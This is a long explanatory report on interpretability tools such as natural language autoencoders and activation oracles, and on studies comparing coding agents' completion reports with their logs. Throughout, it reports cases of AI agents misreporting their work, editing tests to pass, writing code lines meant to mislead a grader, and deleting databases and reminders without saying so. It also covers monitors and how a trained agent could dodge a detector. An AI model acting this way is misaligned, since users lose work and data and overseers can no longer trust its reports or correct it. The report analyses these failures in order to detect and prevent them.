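Training can make a model's messages or its written reasoning less honest. Interpretability researchers try to get around this by examining the numbers a model computes while it writes. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record these numbers, but understanding them is much harder. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes this research, says of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

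### Activations, features and graphs

A language model splits text into words and parts of words and passes each piece through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece. An activation for the word "appointments" in the clinic owner's request might encode that the text is about a booking system and that someone is asking for a change.

Most of the numbers that make up a model's internal activity contribute to several unrelated ideas. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the hope of reading a network as people read a computer program, and explain why this mixing makes that difficult. Researchers can partly undo the mixing by training a second network to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, a pattern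 that ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as chocolate in recipes. A person or another model then names the feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

Even perfect features would not make the whole network readable. Turner and colleagues point out that the model passes its features through a limited space, so two features that are never active together can still appear strongly connected. A diagram of every connection would therefore include many that do nothing useful.

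An attribution graph covers a single output from one run of the model. It estimates how much each active feature contributed to that output and shows the main routes from the user's words to the answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and traced how it reached its answer, 95. They found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed that it ended in 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

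When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and to add by practising on examples.

Someone who only needs the sum loses nothing by believing the explanation, but it would mislead an engineer looking for likely mistakes. An engineer who assumed the school method would check sums with a lot of carrying, instead of looking for the mistakes that the two sets of features suggest, which are answers that have the right last digit but are wrong by ten.

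*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, closer to an agent's work, from a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

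The attribution graph showed that the model had already worked out an answer while reading the question. A feature for "ends in 91" from that stage outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's incorrect result. The model was right in this test, but if an agent expected a backup to succeed, the same mechanism could lead it to report success after the tool had returned an error.

### Translating activations into sentences

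Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also introduced the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

Both copies first practise on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and writes what a model would probably be attending to at the point where each piece breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After that, the two train together without any model answers. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation and earns a higher reward for those from which the reconstructor gets closer to the original. The researchers measure success as follows:

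> share recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The score is usually between 0.3 and 0.4 after the practice stage and between 0.6 and 0.8 after the joint training.

This check is indirect because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate." Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the indirect check tests the wrong thing, since a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. If the verbalizer always wrote "a doctor shreds invoices" when an agent was about to rebuild a table, the reconstructor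 could learn to recreate the right activation from that false sentence and score well.

To look for private codes of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so a code hidden in the exact wording is unlikely. These tests do not fully answer Šekrst and Geld, because a false description remains false when it is paraphrased or translated.

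A better answer comes from an experiment in which the researchers edited a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but the description had evidently captured something that influenced the rhyme.

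### How often the sentences are wrong

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for openly available models. They split the descriptions into separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text the original model had been reading. The text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims.

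In one example, the text included a singer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. The error rate covers claims about the text, not about the model's plans, so a description that correctly reported a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" could count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared.

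Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They therefore read many descriptions for common themes and distrust single details. In their tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, however, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. They propose a different reward, based on how well a description narrows down the range of possible activations. This reward slowed the rise without making the descriptions much less useful.

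Another remedy is to reward true statements directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A verbalizer can avoid errors by making few specific claims, much as an agent can avoid complaints by sending reassuring messages.

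### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers in *Activation Oracles*. In some examples, the oracle had to state an instruction the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words just before or after the activation.

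The researchers tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that read internal activity. An investigator who relied on the oracle would still have got most of the secret words wrong. On models following a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent.

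*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that activation oracles' answers are often too vague to disprove, and that an oracle confidently makes up details when pressed for them. Some apparent successes occurred because an oracle can infer the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text. Such an answer contains nothing that another capable model couldn't work out by reading the same text.

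In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the oracles' training but found that the oracles still frequently made things up. The researchers suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent but left an answer for only 19 percent of the items. Per 100 questions, that is about 18 correct answers, one wrong answer and 81 questions left unanswered. That could suit an engineer who has another way to investigate the unanswered questions.

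The question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to an unprompted description than to an oracle's reply, because asking whether the model thought the user was Russian already suggests an answer. Lemkin's question to Replit's agent suggested an answer too. An oracle might answer yes to "Did the agent think this was staging?" just because yes is a plausible reply.

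### What an activation may not contain

Internal activity can reveal things that a model does not report. In one test, Bazzani and Mossing asked a small Qwen model to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. Its activations contained information that it could not readily use to answer a direct question.

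They had less success in finding out why a model had made a mistake. They showed the Qwen model 30 exam questions with a square beside each correct option as a hint, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description of its activation whether the square had caused the mistake. Changes to the autoencoder improved most other abilities, but not this one.

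Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activations may carry little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. That would fit the CHIVE experiments, in which tools for reading internal activity did not help predict the effect of editing a prompt. Engineers might correctly learn from a description of the activations that an agent represented a table as test data, but not whether a clearer label would have saved the table. They still have to change the label and run the agent again to find out.

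### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is producing usable tools.

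Lindsey also gives reasons from outside the laboratory, including the decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind, where the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly.

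Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A company should therefore not let an agent change a live database just because a monitor of its internal activity flagged no problems.

### What the clinic owner would learn

If a flawless tool existed, its report to the clinic owner on the deleted appointments table might show that the model had represented the table as disposable test data, and that features for rebuilding a table had outweighed those for adding a column. That report would answer the fifth question, how the model came to choose the change, better than anything the agent could write about itself.

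The owner would still not know that 412 patients were about to lose their appointments, because the report explains the agent's choice but not its effects. Someone has to count the rows in the clinic's database to find the number of affected patients. If the agent never looked at the bookings, its activations contain nothing about how many there are, so no tool can extract that number from them.

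It would be different if the agent had noticed the bookings and left them out of its message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, a type of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written output did not explain the line, but descriptions of its activations presented it as a way to mislead the grader. An owner would want to know if an agent had done something similar.

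Showing such descriptions directly to owners is unrealistic for now, because they would have to separate a finding like this from many invented details. They could also misread an accurate description. In the test with the rigged tool, the descriptions referred to deception at the point where the model gave its answer, but not earlier. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. A clinic owner who saw the word "deception" would probably think the agent had lied.

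The published error rates also measure what a specialist or a language model can get from a description, and a lay reader may get much less. Lek and colleagues, Bazzani and Mossing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues all used language models as judges. Two members of the Fraser-Taliente team also graded 186 descriptions by hand to check one of their automatic graders.

### Audits by specialists

Specialists can already use these tools to investigate an agent on the owner's behalf. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned that language long before the reply began, as if the model had classed the user as a non-native English speaker. Anthropic's researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but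 not the reply. They could then confirm the cause without relying on the descriptions.

An audit of the PocketOS deletion could work the same way. Anthropic could run the saved session through the same model and read its activations from when the agent chose which volume to delete. The agent's account would be supported if descriptions of several neighbouring words all referred to staging, and engineers could then repeat the task with a clearer label.

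Only someone with the model's parameters can do this, which for a commercial model normally means its developer. Neither Crane nor a clinic owner could commission such an audit independently. The method also takes a lot of computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to train an autoencoder for a medium-sized open model. They consider it impractical to describe every step of a transcript longer than about ten thousand words or parts of words, and an agent can exceed that in one job. A developer might investigate a deletion that made the news, but probably not one that affected a single clinic. Small customers would benefit mainly when an audit exposed a habit, such as rebuilding tables unnecessarily, and the developer corrected it for everyone.

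### Automatic warnings

A warning system can work without anyone reading the descriptions if it uses a probe, a small program that looks for one pattern in the activations and takes much less computation to run than an autoencoder. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both developed probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with dangerous weapons or cyberattacks. These probes are designed to detect users' intentions, so they would not catch an honest agent's mistake. The Jacobian lens, another simple tool, lists concepts that a model represents at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

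For a clinic, the most useful warning of this kind would be that an agent is making something up. Bazzani and Mossing gave the Qwen model office tasks, such as checking a status, that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model had represented the result as fake. The scores varied too much between training runs to compare different autoencoders, so these descriptions are promising but not yet dependable as a warning.

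False alarms would be a problem too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing tests. An alarm for data loss could similarly go off when a user only discussed deleting something. At the same 4 percent rate, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would have 400 false alarms a day.

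The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that monitoring can trigger either an automatic safeguard or human review, and cautions that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. An automatic safeguard would suit the clinic better. An alarm could pause the deployment while an ordinary program ran the change on a copy of the data and counted the appointments before and after. The owner would then read "This change would erase 412 future appointments" and would not need to know which pattern had set off the alarm.

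The same program could run before every change to a table that contains data, whether or not an alarm had gone off. That would catch the clinic's deletion even if the agent did not know the bookings existed. Monitoring the model's activations is most useful where checking the database cannot help, for example when an agent falsely reports that it tested a backup.

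## Agents' reports of finished work compared with the logs

The software surrounding an agent logs the commands the agent runs. If the agent falsely reports that it tested a backup, people can find out by checking the log for the test, without reading the agent's activations. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' messages with their logs across 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command.

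The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings that developers chose to share. About 83 percent of the sessions used Claude Code. These users could read code, and an agent might write differently to someone who can't, such as a clinic owner.

### How to measure omission and drift

A session can leave three records: the agent's plan, if it states one; the software's log of what the agent does; and the agent's last message, which serves as its completion report. The researchers sorted the steps in each record into six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organising the work, and other. A language model picked out the steps and claims from the agents' prose.

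Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

> omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Drift towards the plan, which the researchers call repair, depends on the order of the action types. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest series of types that appears in the same order in two records, with gaps allowed:

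> drift = (LCS of report and plan ÷ claims in the report) − (LCS of report and log ÷ claims in the report)

Drift lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the log.

Suppose a clinic's text reminders go out an hour late, and the owner asks an agent to fix them. The agent plans to read the reminder code, back up the database, correct the time zone and run the tests. These steps are classified as read, execute, write and execute, respectively. The log shows ten actions.

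| | Logged action | Type | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the reminder code | Read | Yes |
| 2 | Opens the settings file | Read | No |
| 3 | Corrects the time zone | Write | Yes |
| 4 | Opens the list of late reminders | Read | No |
| 5 | Rewrites part of the reminder code | Write | No |
| 6 | Switches off one of the tests | Write | No |
| 7 | Runs the remaining tests | Execute | Yes |
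| 8 | Restarts the booking system | Execute | No |
| 9 | Opens the queue of unsent reminders | Read | No |
| 10 | Deletes 37 unsent reminders | Execute | No |

The agent then reports: "I read through the reminder code, backed up the database, corrected the time zone and ran the tests." Three of these claims refer to logged actions, and the claim about the backup refers to none. Omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

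The report's four claims have the same types in the same order as the plan, so the first part of the drift formula is 4/4. The log contains no command followed by an edit, so only three of the report's types appear there in the same order, and the second part is 3/4. Drift is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

A better report would be: "I corrected the time zone, switched off one test and deleted 37 unsent reminders." It also refers to three of the ten actions, so omission is again 0.7. The types of these actions are write, write and execute. The plan contains two of these types in order and the log contains all three, so drift is 2/3 − 3/3 = −0.33.

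A misleading report and a useful one therefore have the same omission score. Their drift scores differ here only because of the order of the types. If the agent had restarted the system before its first edit, the first report would have a drift of 0, even though the claim about the backup would still be false.

### What the sessions showed

Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had a log and a usable report, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, even a claim such as "I updated all twelve pages", so a report with four claims about 59 actions has an omission score of at least 0.93.

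Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, which is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied. The average F1 score, which combines how much of that list was right with how much of the log it covered, was 0.202. But an entirely accurate report with four claims about 59 actions would score only about 0.13 if the model listed one action per claim, which is close to the median score of 0.14. The average and median mainly reflect how short the reports are. They don't measure whether reports are true or what a person would learn from one.

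According to the paper's abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. In the detailed results, however, the omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is far too small for an omission to serve as a warning that the code will need correction.

The researchers could calculate drift for 2,327 sessions. The median was exactly zero, so reports in general were no closer to the plan than to the log. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were usually closer to the log when the agent had carried out every planned step in order, and usually closer to the plan when the agent had abandoned most of it.

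Part of this relationship follows from how drift is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence of step types that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so drift cannot be above zero. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, which barely changed the relationship, but this does not remove the constraint. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the rise would occur anyway. Until someone does that, the result is only moderate evidence that agents describe what they planned instead of what they did.

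### The measure that failed validation

The researchers also tried to measure how many claims the log did not support. A program matched the claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the others. Together they classed 35.3 percent of claims as unsupported.

To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of the claims it had judged, by hand and without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 56 percent. After correcting for chance, this gives an agreement score of 0.185, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims, while the researchers accepted only 36 percent.

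The study therefore cannot establish that about a third of agents' claims are unsupported. The researchers suspect that the true share is higher, because the model was lenient, but they draw no conclusion from the figure. The hand-coded result cannot replace it, because it covers only claims that the program could not match. The same model also supplied many of the matches used to calculate the omission score. The researchers argue that leniency in those matches would credit reports with too many actions, so true omission could only be higher.

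One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any of them. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contains no command that creates one. A person who cannot read code could understand either discrepancy if the software described it in a sentence.

### Which omissions matter to a non-expert

A report that covered all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and few people would read it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 1,177 steps that agents took in everyday web tasks, such as finding the cheapest apartment in a city, and judged that a person checking the answer needed only 25 percent of them. The rest were mostly page loading, abandoned searches and failed attempts. The proportion may be different for software work, but a good summary will also leave out most actions.

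An omission matters if the missing fact would change what the clinic owner does next. An owner who knew about the 37 deleted reminders could phone those patients. The owner might also ask why the agent had switched off a test. The restart matters only if it interrupted someone. The agent can usually leave out which files it read, unless it opened patients' records unnecessarily.

The omission formula cannot detect the missing backup, because the log contains only what the agent did. On average, agents in the study abandoned 28 percent of their planned steps. They may often have had good reasons, but a user who has read the plan will assume the backup exists unless the agent says it skipped that step.

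*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month and did not warn the developer about the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. A sentence stating the monthly price would have been enough warning, and understanding it would have required no technical knowledge.

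Agents' reports could mention every irreversible action without becoming much longer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 0.3 percent of actions matched their patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. They do not report how often agents mentioned those commands, though that figure would be more useful to a non-expert than the overall omission score. Such patterns also miss many irreversible commands. They would probably not have matched the commands that deleted Lemkin's and Crane's databases, since one updated a database's structure and the other was a request to a hosting company.

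### How often agents misreport their work and what it costs

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including most of those in SWE-chat. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58 percent of these episodes. In one case, an agent reported that all ten parts of a task were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed because a column was missing from the database.

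The 22.58 percent is a share of the episodes, so it does not mean that agents misreported their work in more than a fifth of sessions. It also leaves out any false report that a developer believed.

In 90.5 percent of all episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The harm may have stayed small because developers noticed problems early. In 91 percent of the cases where the conversation showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it only after the developer pushed back. A clinic owner may not know that there is anything to object to.

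Episodes became less frequent over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. This may partly reflect a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting was more common. Within each kind of agent, the growth in that share could have been due to chance.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked reports whether or not a developer had complained. Of 435 reports from SWE-chat, 37 percent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They call such claims unfaithful, although most are about what the agent did or achieved rather than why it made a decision. The 37 percent figure is the best available estimate of how often reports contain errors, though it still comes from developers' public projects.

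The researchers also followed cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the error. Resolving the error took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's running time, although the median running time was under six minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking. In 69 percent of the admitted errors that the researchers could classify, the agent had overstated its success.

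In one case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version, and the new one had not started. A non-expert who opened the site would have found it working and probably believed the agent.

### Linking each claim to a log entry

One remedy is to show each claim alongside its evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that records a coding agent's session and draws a graph connecting claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a software library, tested it, and then found and fixed a problem with missing data. In its final message, the agent mentioned only one passing test run. The graph showed which run had tested the original function and which had tested the fix.

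A language model draws the connections and can get them wrong, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records available for checking. They demonstrated the tool on two tasks but did not test whether it helps people.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea on 14 people from a university who checked web agents' answers. One condition showed the relevant web pages with the evidence highlighted, and the other gave ordinary links to the pages. With highlighting, participants were more confident, and those who submitted a correct answer took 130 seconds on average instead of 168. Participants were right 82 percent of the time with highlighting and 75 percent without it, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The evidence, such as prices and search filters, was also easy to read, so a clinic owner who clicked on "corrected the time zone" and saw a line of code would gain less.

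The owner would learn more from being told when a claim has no matching entry in the log. "The log contains no backup" is easy to understand and exposes the false claim in the example. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results, such as "the bug is fixed", when no action in the log checked them. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents also state what remains unchecked. The clinic's agent could write, "The remaining tests pass, but I have not sent a real reminder."

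But linking claims to the log does not reveal actions that the agent never mentions. Every claim in the better of the two invented reports has a matching action, and that would still be true if the report left out the 37 deleted reminders. Software therefore also has to check the log for deletions, new costs and changes in who can see the data, and list any that the report omits.

### Requiring a reason for every command

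Another remedy is to require the agent to explain each command before it runs. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) tests a design from a Swedish research group that includes the software engineer Martin Monperrus. The program that runs the agent's commands blocks each one until the model gives a reason and assigns the command one of seven types, such as collecting information, making a lasting change or undoing an earlier one. After the command runs, the program compares the files with their earlier state. It records a contradiction if a file changed during a command that the model had labelled as only collecting information.

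The researchers gave two openly available models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. A model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. The models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, and disclosed the cheating in their stated reasons in 44 of those 49. One stated reason was that a table of expected answers would "pass the unit tests".

This result is promising, but it depended almost entirely on the models disclosing their cheating. The automatic comparison found contradictions in only three runs, and the models had disclosed the cheating in all three. It could not catch the models that wrote code to fit the faulty tests, because they used an editing tool for which the program assigns the action's type itself. Human raters found the disclosures by reading the reasons given for the actions that carried out the cheating. Someone who did not know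 which actions those were would have to search every reason in the session.

An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Google's accidental training run suggests that a company could make those reasons less honest by penalising agents for what they disclose. Still, a reason the agent gives before running a command is better evidence of why it ran the command than a later apology like the PocketOS agent's.

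The experiment cut off network access so that every lasting effect appeared in files the program could compare. But an agent that deploys software has to change other computers, so the program would also have to check the hosting company's systems. Comparing only local files would miss a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, because it would have left those files unchanged.

### Having a second model read the record

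A second model can read far more than an owner would, but it has to tell bad work from good. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one, and the customer reviews always included evidence of the fault. The researchers varied the account of how an assistant had supposedly reached the recommendation, from none at all to a detailed description of checking each requirement.

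With a detailed account, the models rejected 100 percent of bad recommendations, up from an already high 99.3 percent without one, but they also wrongly rejected 60 percent of good recommendations, up from 39 percent. The increase in wrong rejections varied greatly between models. With the most elaborate account, one Qwen model wrongly rejected 96 percent of good recommendations, up from 58 percent, while the rates for two Claude models changed little.

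Many of the false alarms occurred because the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. Adding the name reduced the Qwen model's false alarm rate from 96 to 65 percent. For software, this suggests labelling every log entry with the system it affected, such as staging or production. However, the experiment used invented accounts of checking, and a real log might affect a model differently.

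A reassuring report can mislead a model as well as a clinic owner. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service agents that claimed success when the database showed they had failed. Models that read the conversations scored at most 0.65 at telling these cases from real successes, where guessing would score 0.5. They tended to accept confident closing messages as true. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

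FaithDetector, a newer system built by Yang and colleagues, did much better by using GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report separately against the record of the work. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find such claims, it caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring more proof than necessary. In one, it flagged a claim because nobody had confirmed the existence of a file that an installation command normally creates.

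Even at that accuracy, a clinic owner who receives an alarm has conflicting results from two models and no way to tell which is right. It would be better for the software to send the disputed claim back to the agent and require the missing check before the owner sees the report.

A company might also train its agent to avoid the detector's alarms, and the agent could then learn to make fewer claims. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by scoring an overstated report, an accurate report and a report too cautious to be useful, all describing the same work. A good scoring method would rate the accurate report highest.

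## Generated explanations of failed deployments and software behaviour

A failed deployment is easier to notice than a false report, because the new version does not go live and the platform marks the run as failed. The cause is harder to find, because it is usually recorded in a long log that only engineers can read. Language models can explain these logs in plain language. Several research groups have asked people what they think of such explanations, but fewer have tested whether the explanations help anyone repair the fault.

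### What a failed deployment leaves in the log

GitHub Actions is a service that builds, tests and deploys software in a series of automated steps. It logs the time, result and any error messages for each step. *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project whose developers had to work through more than 20,000 lines of logs.

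Most lines in such a log record routine work, and some of the errors are harmless. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues explain in *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) that programs often log errors and then recover from them, while the message developers see first may mention only a timeout.

Even a short error message can be hard to interpret. One log in the GitHub study contained the error "failed to load the Docker image 'bids/validator': No such file or directory". A Docker image is a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. To fix the error, the developers had to study both Docker's settings and the structure of their own tool, although the message seems to mean only that a file is missing.

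### How developers rated the explanations

Valenzuela-Toledo and colleagues collected 348 failure logs from active JavaScript projects. In a pilot, five developers rated explanations by three openly available models. The researchers chose Llama 3, from 2024, and gave it one worked example. For the main study, they selected ten failures and showed each log beside its explanation.

They invited 811 contributors to such projects, and 31 took part. Just over half had more than 11 years' experience. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with ten statements, including these six.

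| Statement about the explanation | Fully agreed | Partly agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reflects the details and context of the failure | 50% | 32.6% | 82.6% |
| It accurately diagnoses the failure | 48% | 30.4% | 78.4% |
| Its reasoning is sound | 54% | 33.1% | 87.1% |
| It clearly outlines the next steps | 53.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| It addresses my needs without being too general | 42.2% | 32.7% | 74.9% |
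| I am confident in the diagnosis | 43.7% | 37.1% | 80.8% |

The paper's main finding is that over 80 percent of developers rated the explanations positively for correctness on simpler logs. That figure includes partial agreement, and developers fully agreed with the diagnosis in fewer than half of the ratings. They endorsed the reasoning more often than the diagnosis, so a developer could apparently find an explanation well argued and still doubt its conclusion. The researchers did not compare the explanations with the repairs that eventually worked, so the ratings measure only how correct the explanations seemed to developers.

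Explanations of shorter logs received higher and more consistent ratings than those of longer logs. The researchers conclude that the model's explanations of complex failures often lacked accuracy and detail. They attribute this to the many irrelevant log entries and recommend filtering logs first. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) found something similar when they gave models 93 different combinations of information about 12 bugs. Including the code and the failing test improved the explanations, while large amounts of general text made them vaguer.

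### Accuracy since 2025

Newer systems do better on long logs. Ziftci and colleagues built a tool that explains failed tests of several programs working together. The failures had a median of 2,801 log lines each. Three experts judged the tool successful on 64 of 71 real failures, or 90 percent. They counted an explanation as successful if its conclusion or any log line it listed pointed to the cause. Unlike an engineer, a clinic owner cannot use a relevant log line if the conclusion is wrong.

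In the other seven cases, crashes had prevented the system from saving the necessary logs. The tool is instructed not to guess without them, and it has returned a message to developers about 20 times saying that more information is needed. One developer asked, "Doesn't it have all the logs?" The refusal annoyed some developers, but it is safer for a non-expert than a confident guess.

*Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management in CI/CD* (2026) reports that a model without specialist knowledge of the system identified the failed job in 64 of 76 past failures on a pipeline that delivers SAP's database software.

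Developers' ratings of a diagnostic tool can differ considerably from its accuracy. Google's developers rated the tool's diagnoses by clicking a button, and 51 clicks (63 percent) were for "helpful" and 30 for "not helpful". Ziftci and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied people are more likely to click. Some developers also wanted a repair instead of a diagnosis, even an accurate one.

### What less and more experienced developers wanted

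According to the abstract of the GitHub study, less experienced developers were more positive about the context in the explanations, while experienced ones preferred concise summaries. The evidence for this is weak. Only about ten participants had five years' experience or less, the paper doesn't break ratings down by experience, and the researchers found "minimal variation" between experience levels in whether people thought they could act on an explanation.

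Participants asked for different things in their written comments. One called instructions such as "Edit the file" superfluous for a developer, while another wanted explanations that beginners could learn from. Requests for context, such as links and the names of conflicting components, made up 27 percent of the comments, and requests for brevity made up 18 percent.

Familiarity with automated pipelines may matter more than years of experience. Participants who used pipelines in their main work gave a median rating of 4.5, compared with 3.2 from those who did not. The second group had only about six people, but they were the participants most like a clinic owner.

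### One failure explained to three readers

Suppose the clinic owner has cancelled the text-messaging key that leaked, and the next deployment fails. The log ends with this invented but typical message:

> Error: required environment variable SMS_API_KEY is not set. Process completed with exit code 1.

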